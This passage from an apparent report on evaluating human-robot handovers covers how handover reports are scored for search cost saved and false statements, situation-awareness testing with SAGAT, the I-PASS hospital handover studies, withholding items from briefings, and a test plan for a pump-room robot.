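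Bishop and colleagues scored each report by how much searching it would save the successor. For every patient, the successor needs to know where the patient is, what the patient needs and where to get it. Each of these has a cost, which is the effort of finding it out with no report at all. An exact, correct statement saves the whole cost. For a correct but vague location, the share saved is:

credit = 1 − (rooms left to search ÷ rooms to search without the report)

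If a patient could be in any of five rooms and the report narrows this to two, it scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Naming the right room scores 1, although the formula would give 0.8. A report that a patient needs "medicine", when the patient needs the gold medicine, scores 0.5.

False statements have a separate score. Each one adds the full time it would take to find that kind of fact without help. If a pump-room operator needs a tool that is in locker 2, and searching all five lockers without help would take ten minutes, a handover that names the wrong locker adds ten minutes to the score.

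| Statement in the handover | Search cost saved | Cost of false statements |
|---|---|---|
| "In locker 2" | 10 minutes | 0 |
| "In locker 2 or 3" | 6 minutes | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| "In locker 4" | 0 | 10 minutes |

Keeping the two scores separate shows a designer what to fix. A report with a low saving needs more facts, while one whose false statements do a lot of harm needs better checking.

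A language model picked out the facts in each report, and fixed rules then scored them, so no model judged how good a report was. People repeated 30% of the model's work. Their agreement with it was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the scores contain some error.

### Results from 13 unfinished games

The table shows medians in the game's units of search cost. The merged reports here are the shorter kind, which left out completed actions. The combined cost is the remaining search plus three times the cost of false statements.

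| Report | Search cost saved | Cost of false statements | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's own | 159 | 136 | 1,151 |
| Log and player's report, merged | 549 | 46 | 370 |
| Small language model given both sources directly | Similar to merged | 180 | 773 |
| Log alone | Less than merged | 0 | 275 |

Merged reports saved more than three times as much searching as the players' own reports, and false statements in them did about a third as much harm. Most of the remaining errors were names or places that players had misremembered and that the log had no evidence against. When the small model, GPT-4.1 mini, got both sources directly, it kept many of the players' mistakes and added others that were in neither source.

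The log alone had a lower combined cost than the merged reports, even though it saved less searching, because false statements had a weight of three. A typical merged report left about 233 units of searching, and its 46 units of false statements added about 137 after weighting. A typical report from the log alone left 275 units of searching and added nothing for false statements. Including the player's account therefore saved around 40 units of searching but added 46 unweighted units of false statements. This suggests that the two kinds of report would be about level if false statements had a weight of one, though the calculation is rough because medians don't add up exactly.

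Bishop and colleagues chose the weight of three by judgment, reasoning that someone with a false location goes to the wrong room and then still has to search. Because the weight was a judgment, they based their conclusions on the separate scores.

A single weight would work badly in the pump room. If the operator wrongly reports that the walkway is unsafe, the robot takes a longer route, but if the walkway is unsafe and nobody reports it, the robot may fall through. An omission can be far worse than a false statement, and a handover made from the log alone would omit the walkway every time. A designer should set the two penalties separately for each important fact.

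The merging steps were largely unnecessary with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Its median combined cost was 203 when it got both sources directly and 233 when it used the merging steps, and the typical report contained no false statements either way. The steps had mostly made up for the small model's weakness. They may still suit a robot whose onboard computer can run only a small model. They also record each fact's source and each conflict, which would help anyone investigating an accident.

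### What the score leaves out

These results come from a game, and nobody took over any of the 13 unfinished rounds. The search savings are estimates of what a successor would gain, so they can't show whether a real successor would read the report properly or believe it.

Advice also adds nothing to the score. On average, about 35% of the clauses in the players' reports were strategy, warnings and other lessons from experience, though this ranged from none to 66%. One player, for example, recommended concentrating on a single patient at a time. The players' own reports were therefore probably more useful than their score of 159 suggests. But the players were new to the game and writing for a complete beginner, and an experienced operator writing for a colleague might include less advice.

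In the pump room, a comment such as "valve 4 is stiff for the first half-turn" could stop the next operator from assuming the valve is jammed. Bishop and colleagues suggest keeping such comments in the person's own words and marking them as unverified.

A simpler check is to sort errors by type, which doesn't require estimating how much harm each missing or wrong fact could do. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, two clinicians acted out five handovers from an operating room to an intensive care unit while an AI assistant listened and wrote notes, then sorted the assistant's errors into omissions, wrong output, additions, and irrelevant or misplaced text. Misplaced text is worth counting separately when the receiver is a robot. If "walkway unsafe" ends up in the comments on valve 5, a person may still see it, but route-planning software that reads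 only the map won't use it.

### Asking receivers what they know

The usual way to measure what a person has understood is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The researcher pauses a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions about the situation, then compares the answers with the truth. For the operator who takes over at valve 3, the questions could cover all three levels of situation awareness:

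- Perception: What is the arm holding? Which valves are closed?
- Comprehension: Why can't the robot move?
- Projection: What will happen if you reverse now?

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, each question should be clear and relevant to the operator's work, with an answer that is plainly right or wrong. "Is the robot in a difficult position?" would fail this test.

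When people work beside a real robot, the researcher has to stop the robot as well. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), participants stood still while their headset display turned white and the robot paused. A researcher drove the robot along a fixed route on a set schedule so that it would be in the planned place at each pause. The method can also be combined with takeovers. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), people supervised two simulated ground vehicles and took over at obstacles, with SAGAT pauses at other points on the route.

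In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) compared 38 ways of measuring awareness, using 14 earlier reviews that covered at least 477 studies. SAGAT had the strongest evidence. It detected the difference in awareness that researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended. These figures come from reviews by Mica Endsley, who developed the method, so the evidence isn't fully independent. Published studies may also have used better questions than a designer would write for an ordinary test.

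Asking people how well they understood the situation is much easier, but Moens and colleagues conclude that such ratings mainly reflect confidence. An operator who feels well briefed may still be thinking of the wrong valve.

If the work can't stop, a researcher can ask the operator questions one at a time while it continues. The best-known method of this kind, the Situation Present Assessment Method, detected expected differences in only 64% of cases. It also worsened performance or workload in six of 15 studies, whereas none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such effects found any.

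Moens and colleagues recommend the following procedure for SAGAT:

| Part of the test | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Practice | Three to five training trials |
| First pause | At least three minutes into a trial |
| Later pauses | At random, three to six minutes apart |
| Number of pauses | At least two or three per scenario |
| Length of a pause | Two minutes at most |
| Questions | About 10 to 15 per pause, across all three levels |
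| Scoring | Separate scores for each pause and level |

A handover test has to adapt this, because what the operator knows in the first half-minute after taking over may matter most. The trial can start several minutes before the transfer, with the operator busy on other work, and then pause at an unpredictable moment soon after the transfer. Some operators should get no briefing, to show how many answers people can work out from the camera picture alone.

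Asking the questions can alert operators to a danger. An operator who has just had to say what the arm is holding will be less likely to reverse, so a designer should measure actions in separate runs, without the questions.

When the receiver is a robot, none of this is necessary, because a designer can read its task list and map immediately after the handover and compare every entry with the truth without disturbing the robot.

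### Timing the first correct action

A more practical test measures how long the receiver takes to do something useful. The designer decides in advance which first actions are correct, such as releasing the arm or checking the tracks, and starts timing when the briefing begins, so that the result includes the length of the briefing.

Every operator has to start from the same situation. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) offers a good model. People supervised a simulated robot exploring a tunnel and could intervene once. Until they did, the robot followed recorded movements, so everyone saw the same run. The researchers logged when each person intervened and where they sent the robot, and could then run the simulation forward to see how well the intervention worked.

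Speed alone can be misleading. In this invented example, five operators try each of two briefings.

| | Correct first action | Average time of the correct ones | Wrong first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short briefing | 3 of 5 | 15 seconds | 2 of 5 |
| Full briefing | 5 of 5 | 21 seconds | None |

The short briefing looks faster only because the average leaves out the two operators who got it wrong. A fairer measure is the share of operators who take a correct first action within a fixed time. Assuming everyone who was right acted within 30 seconds, that share is 100% for the full briefing and 60% for the short one at a 30-second limit.

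A correct action doesn't prove that the operator understood the situation, and Moens and colleagues warn against treating performance as a measure of awareness. A cautious operator might release the arm out of habit, while one who knows about the arm may still reverse because the joystick is confusing. Comparing the results with those of the SAGAT runs helps separate these cases. If most operators can say what the arm is holding but many still reverse, the designer should look at the controls or the training before adding anything to the briefing.

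### Evidence from hospital shift changes

The largest tests of handovers have taken place in hospitals, where researchers can count the mistakes that follow. The best-known programme is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the receiving doctor summarises what they heard so the outgoing doctor can correct it.

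*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) compared 10,740 admissions before and after nine hospitals introduced I-PASS for trainee doctors on children's wards.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Non-preventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that staff had just become worse at recording problems. Spoken handovers took about as long as before (2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4).

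The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a randomly chosen comparison group, so other improvements could have contributed to the drop in errors. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in, although the doctors who classified the errors did not. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included workshops, role-playing, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the results can't show how much the five-part format itself helped.

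In a later study of 32 hospitals, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (2023), the share of spoken handovers with all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and the share of written ones rose from 10% to 74%. The doctors in training reported 47% less harm related to handovers, but knowing about the programme may have affected their reports.

A trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina, which adopted I-PASS in random order, was less encouraging. Handovers again became more complete, but preventable harm stayed at 60.4 events per 1,000 days in hospital. The margin of error ran from 26% less harm to 34% more, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. Intensive care staff may also have already been catching most handover mistakes.

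The hospital results give robot designers a reason to measure mistakes as well as completeness, since handovers can improve without any detectable fall in harm. Designers could easily copy the receiver's summary. Before moving, the pump-room robot could display, "Valves 3 and 4 closed. Walkway closed until someone lifts the ban. Next: valve 5 by the longer route." The operator could then correct any mistake. However, none of these studies measured the benefit of the summary on its own.

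### Withholding one item at a time

A designer can measure what a single item contributes by giving some receivers the full handover and others the same handover without that item. The difference in mistakes between the two groups can then replace a guessed value in the rule for selecting facts. Robot researchers don't seem to have published an item-by-item test of this kind.

Testing each item alone can miss facts that back each other up. The invented results below are for the operator who takes over at valve 3.

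| Briefing | Operators whose first action would damage the valve |
|---|---|
| Full | 10% |
| Without "arm still holds valve 3" | 12% |
| Without "do not reverse" | 13% |
| Without either | 50% |

When two handover items warn of the same danger, tests that remove one item at a time can make each seem almost worthless, because the other gives nearly the same protection. A designer who relied on these tests might remove both. Eight items make 28 pairs, which is too many to test on people, so it makes sense to test only the pairs whose items warn of the same danger.

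Testing the effect of leaving an item out of the briefing takes more people when the effect is smaller. A designer needs about 32 operators for each version of the briefing to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong first actions from 10% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 200 for each version. Such tests with people are therefore practical only for a few items that could make a large difference.

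Removing an item also shortens the briefing, which could speed people up. Replacing the item with a harmless fact of the same length avoids this. Timing has to stay the same too. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) cites a study in which people preferred an early warning with an explanation. They liked an explanation that came with the takeover request less than an early warning with no explanation. Those were only preferences, but an item could similarly look useless in a test because it arrived too late to use.

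The designer can test how well receivers catch false information by replacing an item in the handover with a false one. For example, the briefing could give the water depth as 30 cm when the camera shows water above the 50 cm mark on the wall. The designer then measures the share of operators who notice before driving on. The designer should run this test in a simulator and tell participants afterwards what was false.

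When a robot receives the handover, software can delete or falsify each entry in turn and run the simulation hundreds of times. Researchers did something similar with coding agents, giving them different accounts of the same unfinished work. If deleting "walkway closed" changes nothing, the robot may have the fact from another source. Or its route planner may never read that entry, in which case the operator has been filling it in unnecessarily.

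### A test plan for the pump-room robot

A small team could test the pump-room handovers as follows.

1. Build four scenarios in a simulator: the slip at valve 3, a hose caught in a track, an outdated depth reading, and a return of control after the operator has closed valve 4 and found the walkway unsafe. For each, write down the true state and the acceptable first actions before testing anyone.
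2. Compare each handover with the true state. Count omissions, false or outdated statements, and facts in the wrong place. Correct every error that involves the arm, the walkway or a forbidden action before continuing.
3. Test the robot in the return scenario. Check its task list and map after the handover, then delete or falsify one entry at a time and run the simulation 100 times for each change. With the full handover, any attempt to cross the walkway or reopen a valve is a failure. With an entry missing or false, such an attempt identifies a fact that needs a second safeguard.
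4. Have 12 operators take over in the other three scenarios, in varying order, and record whether each takes a correct first action within 30 seconds of the briefing's start. If a problem affects a quarter of all operators, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 12 will run into it. For a problem that affects 5%, the chance is only 46%, so a clean result doesn't prove that the briefing is safe.
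5. Run SAGAT pauses in the same three scenarios with 12 other operators, half of them without a briefing. Look for dangerous facts that people with the briefing still get wrong.
6. Give 32 new operators the full briefing for the slip at valve 3, and another 32 the same briefing without the two warnings about the arm. If both groups make equally few mistakes, find out whether the camera picture already makes the danger obvious before removing either warning.
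7. Once the robot is in use, ask operators after each takeover what they had to find out for themselves, and compare a sample of handovers with the logs. Add any serious omission to the scenarios, and repeat the tests whenever the software or the briefing changes.
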